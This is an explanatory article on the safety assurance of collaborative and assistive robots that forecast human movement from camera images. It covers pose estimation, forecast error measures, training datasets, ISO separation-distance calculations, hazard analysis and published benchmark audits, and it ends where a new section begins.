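# Safety assurance for robots that predict human movement from cameras

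## How a robot predicts human movement from cameras

A robot that predicts human movement from cameras locates a person's joints in each new image, forecasts where those joints will be a fraction of a second later, and plans its own motion around the forecast. Engineers build such robots so that people and machines can share a workspace without a fence. Safety assurance means gathering evidence that the robot will not injure anyone and judging whether that evidence is good enough. This is hard because the forecast usually comes from a neural network, which nobody can check line by line the way they can check an ordinary program.

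Two settings show the range of the problem. On an assembly line, an industrial arm picks parts from a tray and hands them to a worker, who then turns back to the bench. The arm should stay clear of the worker, but its gripper and the worker's hand must come within centimetres of each other at every handover. In a home or hospital, an assistive robot helps a person with limited mobility to dress, for instance by pulling a sleeve over the hand and up the arm. The robot touches the person for most of the task, the sleeve hides the arm from the camera, and the person may be unable to pull away if something goes wrong.

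### Why the robot needs a forecast

A moving robot arm cannot stop instantly because its computer takes time to react and its motors and brakes take time to bring the arm to rest. If a full stop takes 0.4 seconds, the robot has to stay clear of everywhere the person will be during those 0.4 seconds, and the person's current position only partly determines where that is.

The cautious solution is to assume that a person may move in any direction at a fixed maximum speed, which is called a worst-case motion model. The usual speed is 2 metres per second, taken from ISO 13855, the international standard on how far safeguards must be from a machine. *Vision-Based Safe Human-Robot Collaboration with Uncertainty Guarantees* (Thumm, Frei and colleagues, 2026) uses this figure as its point of comparison. A hand at that speed covers 0.8 metres in 0.4 seconds, so its reachable set, all the points it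 could occupy within that time, is a ball 1.6 metres across. If a worker stands 0.7 metres from the robot's arm, that ball can overlap the arm whatever the worker is doing, so the robot has to move very slowly or stop. Simpler industrial systems stop the robot when anything enters a marked zone, treat every object there as a person, and represent the person as a cylinder as wide as a human arm span.

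A forecast can shrink the region that the robot must keep clear. If a worker is already reaching left for a screwdriver, the hand will very probably not be far to the right 0.4 seconds later, so the robot can go on working there. But the robot then moves through space it would have avoided under the worst-case model, and only the quality of the forecast protects a person who moves differently than predicted.

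### From camera image to motor command

Thumm and colleagues built a complete chain from camera to robot arm, aiming to meet the reliability grade (performance level d) that collaborative robots commonly need. Its steps are typical and can be followed through one example, in which a worker has just begun to reach for a part.

Two cameras photograph the worker at the same instant. A neural network, YOLO26 in this system, finds the joints in each picture and returns a pixel position for each joint and a measure of its uncertainty. Thumm and colleagues track 13 joints. *Scriboora* (Bermuth, Poeppel and Reif, 2025), a comparison of forecasting models, also uses 13: the nose, and both shoulders, elbows, wrists, hips, knees and ankles. A set like this leaves out the fingers, which come closest to the gripper in a handover.

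A pixel gives the direction from the camera to a joint but not the distance. With two cameras, the computer can find the distance by triangulation. It traces a line from each camera's lens towards the joint and places the joint where the lines meet or, since both are slightly off, where they pass closest. A depth camera instead measures the distance at each pixel directly. Thumm and colleagues used one in their trial with a real arm. Bermuth and colleagues favour several viewpoints because a second view helps when something blocks the first. The steps described so far are all pose estimation, which computes the positions of a person's joints from camera images of the present moment.

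The system stores each new 3D pose with earlier ones and uses this recent history to forecast the positions of the person's joints over the next fraction of a second to few seconds. This step is called motion prediction. Thumm and colleagues keep 50 poses at 25 per second, or two seconds of history, from which another neural network predicts ten future poses, the last of them 0.4 seconds ahead. Bermuth and colleagues forecast a full second from the same length of history. The forecast has to cover the time until the robot has stopped, so its required length depends on the robot.

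Thumm and colleagues draw a sphere around each forecast joint to allow for error, then join neighbouring spheres into capsules (cylinders with rounded ends) thick enough to contain the limb. A safety shield called SARA shield then checks the robot's planned movement against these capsules, allowing the robot to move only if it can still stop safely afterwards. The shield takes the next small step of the plan, adds a braking manoeuvre that ends in a complete stop, and tests whether any part of the arm would meet a capsule along the way. If the path is clear, the robot executes the step. If not, it continues on the last movement that passed the test, which already ends in a stop. Since the robot starts from rest, it always has a tested way to halt. This safety argument is sound as long as the person is inside the capsules.

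On a desktop computer with a top-range graphics card, Thumm and colleagues measured a median of 66 milliseconds for the prediction pipeline. Finding the joints took about 13 milliseconds, forecasting about 5, and two checks on whether the inputs looked familiar about 45. New images arrive every 40 milliseconds, so the results lag behind the camera. A hand moving at 2 metres per second travels 13 centimetres in 66 milliseconds. Some forecasting models are far slower. Bermuth and colleagues calculated that a limb at the same speed would travel 333 millimetres during a single run of the slowest model they timed and 2 millimetres during a run of their own, excluding the time for cameras and pose estimation.

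### Measuring the error of a forecast

Researchers usually score both pose estimation and motion prediction by the mean per-joint position error, or MPJPE: the average distance in millimetres between predicted and true joint positions. For a body with J joints,

MPJPE = (e₁ + e₂ + … + e_J) / J

where e_j is the straight-line distance between the predicted and the true position of joint j: the square root of the summed squares of its errors in x, y and z. Take a forecast for one arm, with invented positions in millimetres:

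| Joint | True position (x, y, z) | Forecast position | Distance |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Shoulder | (0, 0, 1400) | (6, 8, 1400) | 10 |
| Elbow | (250, 0, 1200) | (262, 16, 1200) | 20 |
| Wrist | (450, 0, 1300) | (450, 120, 1210) | 150 |

The MPJPE is (10 + 20 + 150) / 3 = 60 millimetres, the same as for a forecast that misses every joint by 60 millimetres. But if a robot leaves 100 millimetres of clearance around the predicted wrist, only the forecast in the table puts the real wrist outside that clearance.

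Mean per joint position error (MPJPE) also averages over many frames, so a rare large miss can disappear among thousands of good forecasts. Ionescu, Papava and colleagues (2014), in *Human3.6M*, raised the opposite objection, that one badly predicted joint can have an unbounded effect on the score for a whole dataset. They proposed also reporting the share of joints that miss by more than a chosen tolerance, which is closer to what a safety engineer wants to know.

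MPJPE scores are comparable only if they also use the same forecast time and the same type of pose. Errors grow with time, so each forecast score applies only to a particular moment, such as 400 milliseconds ahead. Many researchers score relative poses, which leave out the body's movement through the room. The robot needs absolute positions, because a relative forecast can be excellent without including the movement of a person who is walking straight into the robot.

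### Kinds of forecasting model

The simplest forecast repeats the last pose, which is right for anyone who stands still. A constant-velocity forecast carries on the latest movement at the same speed and in the same direction; Bermuth and colleagues use a version that shifts all joints by the same average amount, so that the body keeps its shape. Neither method needs training, and they are the bar that a learned model has to clear. (In the test by Bermuth and colleagues, repeating the last pose missed by 301 millimetres on average after one second, and the best learned model by 143.)

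Among the learned models, graph networks treat the skeleton as joints linked by bones and learn how each joint's movement relates to the others'. Transformers, which also underlie today's language models, learn which past moments matter most for the forecast. Thumm and colleagues' model is a transformer that first represents the movement as a mixture of slow and fast oscillations.

The choice of model family may matter less than one would expect from the number of published designs. Bermuth and colleagues adapted speech recognition networks with only minor changes and matched or beat most of the specialised designs. They also audited 21 published methods and, when training from the released code, could reproduce the reported results of only five without some discrepancy, so it is worth rerunning the test before choosing a model by its published score.

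Generative models predict several possible futures. A worker holding a part may turn left or right, and a model limited to one forecast may predict a movement in between that no one would make. *CacheFlow* (Maeda, Cao and colleagues, 2025) compared how long generative models take to produce 50 two-second forecasts. The times ranged from 1.3 milliseconds for the paper's own model to more than a second for one of the diffusion models, which build a forecast by removing noise in many steps.

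Accuracy scores for these models can be misleading because the usual measures count only the one predicted future, out of 50, that came closest to what the person did. The robot can't know in advance which one that will be. The 50 samples also don't show how probable other futures are, and one of those may include a collision. For this reason, Maeda and colleagues designed their model to compute the probability of a given future directly.

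### What the training data contain

A learned model can only reflect the movements in its training data, and researchers often reuse the same few collections. Most of these were recorded with motion capture, in which cameras around a room track small reflective markers on a person's body.

Human3.6M is the standard dataset for predicting human movement. Ionescu and colleagues recorded 11 professional actors, five women and six men, in an indoor space of about 4 by 3 metres, using motion capture and four video cameras at the same time. The actors performed everyday scenarios such as greeting, eating, phoning and walking. The paper lists 15 scenarios, while IMAR, the Romanian mathematics institute that hosts the data, lists 17. The name refers to the dataset's 3.6 million video frames, which four cameras recorded at 50 frames per second, so they cover only about five hours of movement, much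 of it repetitive. When Ionescu and colleagues counted two poses as distinct only if at least one joint differed by more than 100 millimetres, 12% of the frames were left. The dataset contains no interaction between people and objects, so it leaves out most of what a worker does at a bench.

CMU-MoCap, a dataset from Carnegie Mellon University, covers more activities, including sports and dance. Robotics Center's catalogue page, *CMU Motion Capture Database*, lists 2,605 sequences from 144 people. The dataset lacks video synchronised with the movement, so it can be used to train a model to forecast movement but is awkward for training or testing a pipeline that starts from images.

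*AMASS* (Mahmood, Ghorbani and colleagues, 2019) combines older collections, including CMU-MoCap. It fitted one digital body model to the markers of 15 datasets, producing 42 hours of movement from 346 people. Six years later, Maeda and colleagues counted 24 datasets. The body model includes the skin surface as well as the joints, which is useful for safety work because a robot touches a person's skin, some way outside the joint centres that MPJPE measures.

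3DPW (3D Poses in the Wild) is a dataset recorded outside the laboratory. In *Recovering Accurate 3D Human Pose in The Wild Using IMUs*, von Marcard, Henschel and colleagues filmed people with a hand-held phone while sensors on their limbs recorded orientation and acceleration. The people walk through a city, climb stairs, drink coffee and take the bus, in varied clothing and often partly hidden from view. The dataset is small, with 60 sequences and about 28 minutes of video. The positions used as ground truth are reconstructed by a method that had an average error of 26 millimetres when the team tested it on another dataset.

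Little of the forecasting data resembles a handover or a dressing task. Ionescu and colleagues chose their scenarios from street and office life, and Bermuth and colleagues note that forecasting datasets normally contain no objects or obstacles. They mention one dataset of people in front of a robot, but those people stand in one place and mostly move their arms, and the dataset has no true joint positions to compare a forecast with. Data on close contact between two people is almost as scarce. The training part of CHI3D, which Bermuth and colleagues used for such contact, contains about 13 minutes of movement.

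A distribution shift is a difference between the data a model was trained or calibrated on and the data it receives in use. A single input unlike the training data is an out-of-distribution (OOD) input. Loose work clothes, a wheelchair or a half-fitted sleeve can cause a distribution shift. Developers can also cause one by training the forecasting network on clean motion capture and then feeding it poses from cameras. Bermuth and colleagues point out that a pose estimator's errors are systematic, so they do not average out over two seconds as random jitter would. For example, the estimator may make a forearm too short in every frame.

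For this reason Thumm and colleagues added a runtime monitor, a component that checks during operation whether the model's inputs or outputs can still be trusted. Their monitor scores how unfamiliar each image and each two-second history is to the network. The checks take 45 milliseconds, most of it spent on the images. When an image scores too high, the system replaces the pose from that image with the pose it had forecast for that moment. The robot can then keep moving through a brief disturbance, using a forecast based partly on earlier forecasts.

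## Tracing a prediction error to the movement of the robot

A forecast can injure someone only if the robot acts on it. A 15-centimetre error in the predicted position of a wrist is harmless if the robot is across the room or a separate device would stop it anyway. The same error can result in a crushed finger if the robot has no safeguard beyond the forecast. Hazard analysis identifies how a machine could hurt people before anyone is hurt. For a robot that predicts human movement, this means tracing each possible error from the camera to the motors and recording what the robot would do and who would be in its way.

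The main reference for factory robots is ISO 10218-2, *Robotics — Safety requirements* (2025), which covers building a robot into a workplace. Hartmann, Hamříková and colleagues (2026) compared it with the 2011 edition in *Evolution of Safety Requirements in Industrial Robotics*. The new edition refers integrators, the firms that install the robot, to the general risk assessment method in ISO 12100 and adds a list of what they must consider, including 22 kinds of task from commissioning to disposal. That list is useful for camera systems because a technician lying under the arm to change a cable looks very different from the standing people in most training data. The standard excludes healthcare and aids for people with impairments, so for an assistive robot the calculations below are a guide without formal standing.

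### The planning role and the safety role

The first step in the analysis is to decide whether the forecast has a planning role or a safety role. In the planning role, the forecast only helps the robot choose an efficient movement, and a separate certified safety function protects the person. A safety function is a machine function whose failure can immediately raise the risk of injury, such as stopping the arm when someone steps too close. In the safety role, the forecast is part of the safety function and determines how close the robot may come to the person or how fast it may move. No independent device would stop the robot in time if the forecast were wrong.

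*Data-Driven Configuration of Protective Separation Zones in Collaborative Robot Cells* (2026) describes protection that does not depend on a forecast, so adding one would affect only planning. A laser scanner monitors an inner protective field and an outer warning field around the robot. The robot slows in proportion to how far a person has moved into the warning field and halts when the person enters the protective field. If a designer adds a forecast to such a cell, the robot can steer around a worker before the scanner triggers a slowdown or stop. A bad forecast makes the robot take a clumsy path and stop more often, but the scanner still halts it when someone enters the protective field.

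Using prediction for planning requires an independent safety function, with its own sensor, logic and route to the brakes, that can stop the robot in time whatever the planner commands. One way to check this is to imagine that the planner drives the arm straight at the person at full speed, and to ask whether the person is still safe. A certified sensor alone is not enough to ensure this. *Toward Certified Functional Safety for Industrial Humanoid Robots* (2026) describes a walking robot behind a light curtain, a row of beams that triggers a stop when someone breaks it. The sensor side could be evaluated by established methods, but the stopping time depended on the robot's balancing software and its point in the stride. The paper therefore gives only a bound based on the longest stops measured, not a certified separation distance.

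When a forecast is used for a safety function, everything from the camera lens to the forecast has to reach the performance level required for that function, on a scale from a (lowest) to e (highest). The 2011 edition of ISO 10218 generally called for level d. Hartmann and colleagues report that a binding annex now sets minimum levels for specific functions. The sensor maker SICK explains in its *Interview on the new robot standard ISO 10218* (2025) that the level now depends on the risk in the particular application. Reaching the required level with a neural network means showing that dangerous errors are rare under the conditions of actual use, that results always arrive on time, and that the system detects inputs it cannot handle. The shield designed by Thumm and colleagues has to meet these requirements because it checks the arm only against capsules drawn around forecast joints.

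Designers accept the burden because a robot can be slow when it uses prediction only for planning. In *Embedding ISO 10218 Safety Compliance in Robots via Control Barrier Functions*, Parma, Tonola and colleagues (2026) ran an arm through a pick-and-place task for 15,000 simulated seconds, replaying the same recorded human movements for each controller. Under the classical rule, which assumes that the person keeps approaching at a constant speed, the arm averaged 15% of its intended speed and completed 41 laps. With a controller that extrapolated the person's measured acceleration over the robot's braking time, it completed 994 laps. The comparison overstates the benefit of forecasting, because the faster controller could also dodge sideways while the classical one had to stay on its path.

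In that controller, Parma and colleagues assume that the person's acceleration stays constant while the robot brakes, and they rely on a fixed margin of 0.25 metres to absorb any change. With their settings, an arm moving at 1 metre per second needs 0.55 seconds to react and stop. A person standing still who unexpectedly accelerates at about 1.7 metres per second squared for that long uses up the entire margin, but reaches only 0.9 metres per second, slower than a normal walk.

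In *Uncertainty Aware-Predictive Control Barrier Functions*, Busellato, Cunico and colleagues (2025) let the safety margin vary. Their small neural network forecasts the position of a hand and estimates its own uncertainty, and the robot keeps a larger distance when the uncertainty is high. They report an order-of-magnitude improvement over earlier controllers of the same type. This design is dangerous when the forecast is wrong but its estimated uncertainty is low, because the robot then keeps too small a distance. The tests measured only the distance between the hand and the last section of the robot's arm, so a head or an elbow would need its own protection.

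### How a system drifts into the safety role

A forecast meant only for planning usually takes on a safety role through a series of reasonable changes, rarely through a deliberate decision. For example, someone may shrink the scanner's protective field because the scanner stops the robot too often and the robot has avoided people well for months using the forecast. The worker's safety then depends on the forecast, although the forecasting software has not changed.

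In the separation-zone paper, a tracking error can affect the robot's movement by a less obvious route. A camera box works alongside the laser scanner to track people in the cell, and software turns their positions into a heatmap of where they spend their time. The method uses the heatmap and the cell's layout to derive speeds and safety distances. It then proposes a modified safety configuration and compares it with the old one on cost, cycle time and use of space. The scanner still protects people, but the shape of the area it monitors now depends partly on camera data. If the cameras lose people behind a pillar, the heatmap will show an empty patch there. If an engineer accepts the proposal without recalculating the stopping distance for that patch, the tracking error becomes part of the safety function.

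Drift can also occur when a forecast controls a switch between modes. It may determine which of two protective fields the scanner uses or when the robot can leave a slow mode. In either case, a wrong forecast can weaken the protection.

One design rule prevents most of this. The forecast may make the robot slow down or stop earlier than the certified function requires, but never later. After every change, the team can repeat the risk assessment without the forecast. If the risk is then unacceptable, the forecast is serving a safety function and needs the corresponding evidence.

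### The separation distance

The usual safety function for a robot that shares space with people is speed and separation monitoring, which means keeping the robot far enough from the person, for its speed, that it can stop before contact. The distance it needs is called the protective separation distance, S_p. In the form that ISO published in its technical specification ISO/TS 15066 in 2016, it is a sum:

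S_p = S_h + S_r + S_s + C + Z_d + Z_r

The table uses an illustrative robot that moves towards a person at 1.0 metre per second. It takes 0.1 seconds to react and 0.3 seconds to brake to a halt.

| Term | Meaning | Calculation | Metres |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| S_h | How far the person moves until the robot has stopped | 1.6 × (0.1 + 0.3) | 0.64 |
| S_r | How far the robot moves before it starts to brake | 1.0 × 0.1 | 0.10 |
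| S_s | How far the robot moves while braking | measured | 0.15 |
| C, Z_d, Z_r | How far a body part can intrude before the sensor registers it, plus the errors in the measured positions of the person and the robot | added together | 0.16 |
| S_p | | | 1.05 |

The person's speed of 1.6 metres per second is the ISO 13855 value for a walking body. The value for a reaching hand or arm is 2.0 metres per second, which would raise the total to 1.21 metres. The intrusion term C depends on the sensor. For a light curtain, it allows for a hand passing partway between the beams before breaking one. The humanoid paper gives it as 8 × (d − 14) millimetres, where d is the size in millimetres of the smallest object the curtain reliably detects. A curtain that detects 30-millimetre objects therefore adds 128 millimetres.

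Hartmann and colleagues report that ISO moved the formula into Annex L of ISO 10218-2:2025 and made that annex binding, with the method itself in clause 5.14.5. They describe the new text as considerably more elaborate than the 2016 one. For a real installation, a designer should therefore take the formula's terms from Annex L and not from an older paper or textbook.

ISO 10218-2:2025 cites the 2010 edition of ISO 13855 by date, so only that edition applies for that reference, although a newer one appeared in 2024. According to Drives and Controls' trade page *Safety standard EN ISO 13855*, the 2024 edition has a different general formula and adds separation distances that change during operation, for known and unknown directions of approach. A designer should not assume that a neural network's forecast makes a direction "known" in that sense.

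Controllers often use the sum in reverse, to find the highest speed allowed at the present distance d. Parma and colleagues give this as the classical rule, where a is the robot's braking rate, v_h the person's speed, T_r the reaction time and C now stands for all the allowances together:

v_max = √(v_h² + (a·T_r)² + 2a(d − C)) − a·T_r − v_h

In the example, where a is 3.33 metres per second squared, the rule allows 1.0 metre per second at a distance of 1.05 metres, as it should. At 0.61 metres it allows 0.45 metres per second, and at 0.32 metres the robot has to stand still.

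### What the forecast saves and what it risks

The person's own movement accounts for 0.64 of the 1.05 metres, and it is the only term that a forecast of human movement can shrink. Suppose the worker is turning a screw and the network forecasts that no part of their body will come more than 0.20 metres closer to the robot in the next 0.4 seconds. If the designer replaces 0.64 with 0.20, the distance falls to 0.61 metres, and the robot can work at full speed where the classical rule would have held it below half speed.

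Suppose the worker drops the screwdriver and lunges for it, towards the robot, at 1.6 metres per second. The robot is 0.61 metres away and moving at full speed. Even if it detects the lunge at once, it needs 0.1 seconds to react, during which the gap shrinks by 0.26 metres. It then brakes while the worker keeps coming, and they collide about 0.25 seconds after the lunge began, with the robot still moving at 0.5 metres per second. If the robot had kept the full 1.05 metres, it would have stopped 0.16 metres from the worker, which is the allowance for sensor errors.

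The table's reaction time does not allow for a slow vision system. If a system adds 70 milliseconds, close to the median delay of Thumm and colleagues' pipeline, the person covers another 0.11 metres and the robot another 0.07, so the worst-case distance grows by 0.18 metres to 1.23. With the forecast, the calculated distance grows by only about 0.11 metres, because the forecast has the person moving slowly. If nobody accounts for the delay and the robot still keeps only 0.61 metres, the lunge ends in a collision at almost 0.8 metres per second. The calculation should use the longest delay that can occur, since half of all cycles take longer than the median.

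### When the robot may touch the person

Speed and separation monitoring cannot cover a handover, in which the distance has to reach almost zero. The alternative is power and force limiting, which allows contact but keeps it gentle enough not to injure. *Reactive and Safety-Aware Path Replanning for Collaborative Applications* (2025) describes how a limit on contact turns into a limit on speed. The method treats the body part as a spring with stiffness k. If F_max is the highest force that the body part may bear, the spring can take up an energy of

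E_max = F_max² / (2k)

The energy of the collision is ½μv², where v is the speed at which robot and body part meet and μ combines their effective masses: μ = 1 / (1/m_r + 1/m_h). Setting the two energies equal gives

v_max = F_max / √(μk)

With invented values of 150 newtons for the force, 50,000 newtons per metre for the stiffness, 9 kilograms for the robot and 1 kilogram for the hand, the limit is 0.71 metres per second. This limit applies to the relative speed of the robot and the hand, so the robot's own limit is lower when the hand moves towards it.

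The force and pressure limits depend on the body part and the kind of contact. Hartmann and colleagues report that ISO lists values for 29 body regions and distinguishes clamping, where the body part cannot get away, from impact, where it can recoil. Integrators have to measure the forces and pressures on the finished installation, and contact with the face or head needs a separate assessment. The risk also depends on what the robot is holding. ISO contrasts a small hot metal bolt with a large box of paper tissues, and a speed limit that makes the tissues harmless does not remove the hazard from the bolt's heat.

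Power and force limiting allows the forecast to stay in the planning role at close range, because the speed and force limits still hold if the robot misjudges where a hand is going. These limits slow the robot, so designers want them to apply only when somebody is near. SICK recommends monitored protective fields for this, so that the robot reduces its power only when a person approaches. If a forecast triggers that reduction in place of the protective field, it has moved into the safety role.

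### Sorting errors by their consequences

Once the team has settled the forecast's role and knows the distances, it can go through the errors one at a time. The table uses the worked example, with the forecast in the safety role, the robot moving toward the person at 1.0 metre per second and the person approaching at 1.6 metres per second. The speed at contact is a rough guide to how severe the collision would be.

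| Error | What the robot does | Likely result | Robot's speed at contact (m/s) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Missed person | Treats the space as empty and carries on | Contact without any braking | 1.0 |
| Joint placed 0.20 m too far away | Starts to stop when the person seems 1.05 m away but is really 0.85 m away | Contact, with the robot almost at rest | 0.08 |
| Wrong direction | Works at full speed where the person is about to be | Contact during braking, as in the lunge | 0.5 |
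| Late forecast (70 ms) | Reacts to where the person was | Light contact on its own, hard contact together with a wrong direction | 0.05 or 0.8 |
| False alarm | Slows or stops for nobody | Needless stops, and in time operators who disable the protection | none |
| Left and right swapped | Plans around an arm that seems to leap across the body | Mostly needless stops; contact if the forecast moves the arm away from the robot | none or 0.5 |

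If the forecast is used for planning and the separate safety function works, the robot stops in every case where the table shows a contact. The person is safe, but each stop depends on the safety function, and a poor forecast will trigger it often.

Missing a person is the worst case, and it is hard for the software to detect. When the pose estimator finds no joints, its output is the same whether the room is empty or a worker is crouching behind a trolley. A laser scanner avoids this ambiguity because it reacts to any object in its field, without needing to recognise a human shape.

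The uncertainty allowance exists to cover errors that place a joint too far away. In the example, errors of up to 0.16 metres cause no contact if nothing else has used the allowance. But something else often has, since a knocked camera shifts every joint at once and an overlooked delay of 70 milliseconds uses up more than 0.16 metres by itself.

Swapping left and right can cause a forecast error even though the two wrists are still where the cameras saw them, because the forecast relies on their past positions. If the estimator swaps two wrists that are half a metre apart between one image and the next, 40 milliseconds later, the left wrist appears to have moved at 12.5 metres per second. A check for impossible speeds catches this, but not a swap that lasts through the whole history. Such a swap can make a person appear to face the other way and may lead the network to forecast steps in the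 wrong direction.

False alarms are common even when each forecast is good. A system that produces 25 forecasts per second produces 90,000 per hour, so one false alarm per thousand forecasts means up to 90 interruptions an hour. That many interruptions make work impractical, and somebody will eventually tape over a sensor, widen a tolerance or switch the robot to a mode without monitoring. SICK mentions fewer incentives for manipulation as one benefit of better protection. ISO asks integrators to consider reasonably foreseeable misuse, and this kind of workaround is easy to foresee. The hazard analysis should therefore record frequent false alarms as a cause of injury, with the operator's workaround as the step in between.

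### CHICO: using forecasts to anticipate collisions

In *Pose Forecasting in Industrial Human-Robot Collaboration*, Sampieri, D'Amely di Melendugno and colleagues (2022) tested whether forecasts can warn of contact between people and a real robot. They recorded a dataset called CHICO (Cobots and Humans in Industrial Collaboration), in which 20 operators shared a workbench of 0.9 by 0.6 metres with a KUKA arm. The operators carried out seven actions, including moving light and heavy objects, polishing a tile, lifting pieces onto a high shelf and hammering. Three cameras filmed them, and software computed their joint positions with an average error of about 25 millimetres.

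The time limits and the cramped bench led to 226 collisions. Sampieri and colleagues expected them and used power and force limiting. They capped the arm's speed at 0.2 metres per second, set torque limits for engaging its brakes and added a check at 10 newtons of force. Most of the collisions happened during polishing, when the operators leaned over the tile and could no longer see the robot.

The team first trained their network on sequences without collisions. For four operators who were not in the training data, its average error was 49 millimetres at 0.4 seconds and 85 millimetres at one second. Repeating the last pose gave an error of 111 millimetres at one second. The network's errors grew towards the ends of the limbs, and the average for the right hand at one second was 126 millimetres.

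To anticipate collisions, they forecast the operator's next second of movement from the previous 0.4 seconds and compared the forecast with the robot's path, which they knew because they had scripted it. They modelled limbs and robot links as cylinders and counted a collision whenever a limb came within 13 centimetres of a link. Their network reached a precision of 0.84, so about one warning in six was false, and a recall of 0.54, so it missed almost half of the collisions.

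These figures come from two operators and 21 collisions. If each collision counts once, 11 of 21 is compatible with a true recall anywhere from about 0.3 to 0.7, and that range does not account for how poorly two people represent a workforce. The threshold of 13 centimetres is barely larger than the right hand's average error at one second, so it is not surprising that the system missed many collisions. Collisions with a real robot would be harder to predict, because the robot changes its path in response to the person and its future movement is therefore less certain than a scripted path.

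CHICO also shows how little the average error reveals about collisions. Sampieri and colleagues ran four networks through both tests:

| Network | Average error at 1 s (mm) | Precision | Recall |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| SeS-GCN (their own) | 85.3 | 0.84 | 0.54 |
| STS-GCN | 87.4 | 0.68 | 0.61 |
| MSR-GCN | 90.7 | 0.63 | 0.30 |
| DCT-RNN-GCN | 91.6 | 0.63 | 0.58 |

MSR-GCN and DCT-RNN-GCN differ by less than a millimetre in average error (MPJPE), yet the one with the smaller error anticipated about half as many collisions. The most accurate network ranked third in recall. A team that chose its model by MPJPE could not tell which of these networks would warn the robot in time.

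A recall of 0.54 is too low for the safety role. It could still be useful for planning, because a robot that predicts about half of its collisions can replan to avoid them, while power and force limiting handles the rest. Sampieri and colleagues had a similar use in mind, noting that existing robots detect contact mechanically, which keeps people safe but interrupts the work.

### Injuries on record

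Evidence from accidents would show which of these errors hurt people in practice. *Towards Trustworthy Physical Intelligence* (Yang, Liu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of AI systems that act in the physical world, gives three examples of safety problems. A humanoid robot lost control during a test in 2025 and damaged equipment, and a former safety engineer alleged in a lawsuit that his company's humanoids could strike hard enough to fracture a skull. Only the third example involves an injured person, a pedestrian whom a robotaxi dragged along a street in San Francisco. The car's perception software misclassified the situation, and its planner made the car pull over when it should have stayed where it was. The operator paid a settlement of several million dollars.

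None of the three cases involves a factory or assistive robot that wrongly forecast a person's movement. They are illustrations in a survey, so they don't show how often such injuries happen, and a hazard analysis still needs a search of the accident records for its own industry. Those records may not identify the cause either. If a report describes an arm striking a worker's hand, the system could have missed the person, forecast the movement wrongly or forecast it too late. The report can't be used to distinguish these causes unless the system stored its images, forecasts and motor commands with a common clock.

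The robotaxi case is still useful for the analysis because the harm came from a manoeuvre that is normally cautious. A robot arm has similar cases. Stopping is safe when the person is free to step back, but an arm that stops while pressing a hand against the bench keeps the hand trapped. For each error, the team therefore has to trace both the robot's mistaken movement and the movement or stop it makes in response.

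## How accuracy falls when conditions differ from the training data

The hazard analysis covers how a forecast error of a given size affects a person, but the size of the error depends on the conditions in which the robot works. Researchers usually test forecasts in easy conditions, with exact joint positions from motion capture, an unobstructed view of the person, and test movements that resemble the training movements. The same network's error can be several times larger when its input comes from cameras on a real robot. A team therefore has to measure the error on its own inputs and know which changes in those inputs affect it most.

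### Mistakes in the published scores

Bermuth and colleagues audited 21 methods and found that many of the scores that developers publish are unreliable. They tried to reproduce the reported errors using the developers' released code and trained networks, accepting a difference of up to 1 millimetre.

| Outcome | Methods |
| --- | --- |
| Training from the released code gave the reported error | 5 |
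| Only the released trained network gave it, and training again gave a larger error | 4 |
| Retraining gave a larger error for no reason that anyone could find | 1 |
| The scoring formula or its code contained a mistake | 3 |
| The unit of the error was unclear and part of the code was missing | 5 |
| The code was missing, incomplete or would not run | 3 |

If the released network matches the published score but retrained versions do not, the score applies only to that network. A team that retrains the method on its own data, as it usually must, should expect a larger error.

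One scoring mistake overturned a ranking. The graph network STS-GCN, which was also in the CHICO comparison, had a reported error of 76 millimetres at one second on relative poses, far below its rivals. The corrected error was 117 millimetres, compared with 137 for repeating the last pose. In another case, the TRiPOD benchmark's formula was intended to behave like MPJPE, but it computes a single distance across the coordinates of all joints. If 13 joints each miss by 50 millimetres, MPJPE is 50 and the TRiPOD formula gives 180.

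Units and timing caused further confusion. Five papers reported the same network's one-second error on similarly described tests as 0.79, 148, 0.46, 9.6 and 89. Evaluations of four methods seem to have counted 25 frames as one second on data that runs at 30 frames per second, so the last forecast reaches only 0.83 seconds ahead, where errors are smaller. The usual score for relative poses on Human3.6M also averages over 32 joints, although the model predicts only 22. The others are duplicates and fixed hip joints, and the fixed joints add no error to the average.

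### The same test for every model

Bermuth and colleagues retrained 17 published models on identical data. Each model received two seconds of exact joint positions from Human3.6M and forecast the next second in absolute coordinates. At one second ahead, repeating the last pose gave an error of 301 millimetres, and ridge regression, a simple linear formula fitted to the training data, gave an error of 185 millimetres. Seven of the 17 networks did worse than ridge regression, and one of those seven did no better than repeating the last pose.

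Some of this error comes from the conversion, because most of the models were built for relative poses and ran with their original settings. The result is still a useful warning to a team planning the same conversion for its robot.

MotionConformer, a speech recognition network that Bermuth and colleagues adapted and enlarged, had the lowest error at 143 millimetres, compared with 148 for the best published model. When they trained each of the three best methods five times, the average errors varied by only about a millimetre, so the small lead is probably real. The data made far more difference than the choice among good models. When the team trained and tested MotionConformer on the CMU collection, which includes sports and dance, its error at one second was 201 millimetres.

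### From exact poses to camera poses

All of these scores were measured with exact input, which no robot has unless the people around it wear markers. To measure the effect of inexact input, Bermuth and colleagues ran a pose estimator on the videos of Human3.6M, using several camera views. The dataset already included the true joint positions. They trained the forecasting networks on about 11.5 hours of movement from other collections, then tested them on both the true and the estimated positions. This resembles buying a trained model and installing it in a new place.

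| MotionConformer's training and input | Error at 0.4 s (mm) | Error at 1 s (mm) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Trained on other collections, exact poses as input | 52 | 149 |
| Same network, camera poses as input | 118 | 228 |
| Same network after further training on camera poses | 95 | 177 |

Camera input more than doubled the error at 0.4 seconds, the horizon in the earlier stopping example. The pose estimator was already off by 63 millimetres on average when the forecast began. Small position errors also distort the apparent speed of a limb. If the estimator places a stationary wrist 10 millimetres too far left in one image and 10 millimetres too far right in the next image 40 milliseconds later, the wrist seems to move at half a metre per second.

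The networks differed widely in how well they tolerated the change from exact poses to camera poses. EqMotion, the best of the published models, had an error of 52 millimetres at 0.4 seconds on exact poses, almost the same as MotionConformer. On camera poses, EqMotion's error was 532 millimetres. A team that compared the two only on motion capture data would have had no reason to prefer either.

Further training on camera poses recovered part of the lost accuracy. Bermuth and colleagues used just under two hours of these poses, with the later poses in each sequence as the training targets, so they needed no motion capture. This reduced the error at one second from 228 to 177 millimetres. Adding random noise to the joint positions during the original training, which requires no recordings from the site, reduced the error from 228 to 199 millimetres. Neither method matched the 149 millimetres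 that the network achieved on exact poses.

### Why a camera cannot check its own forecasts

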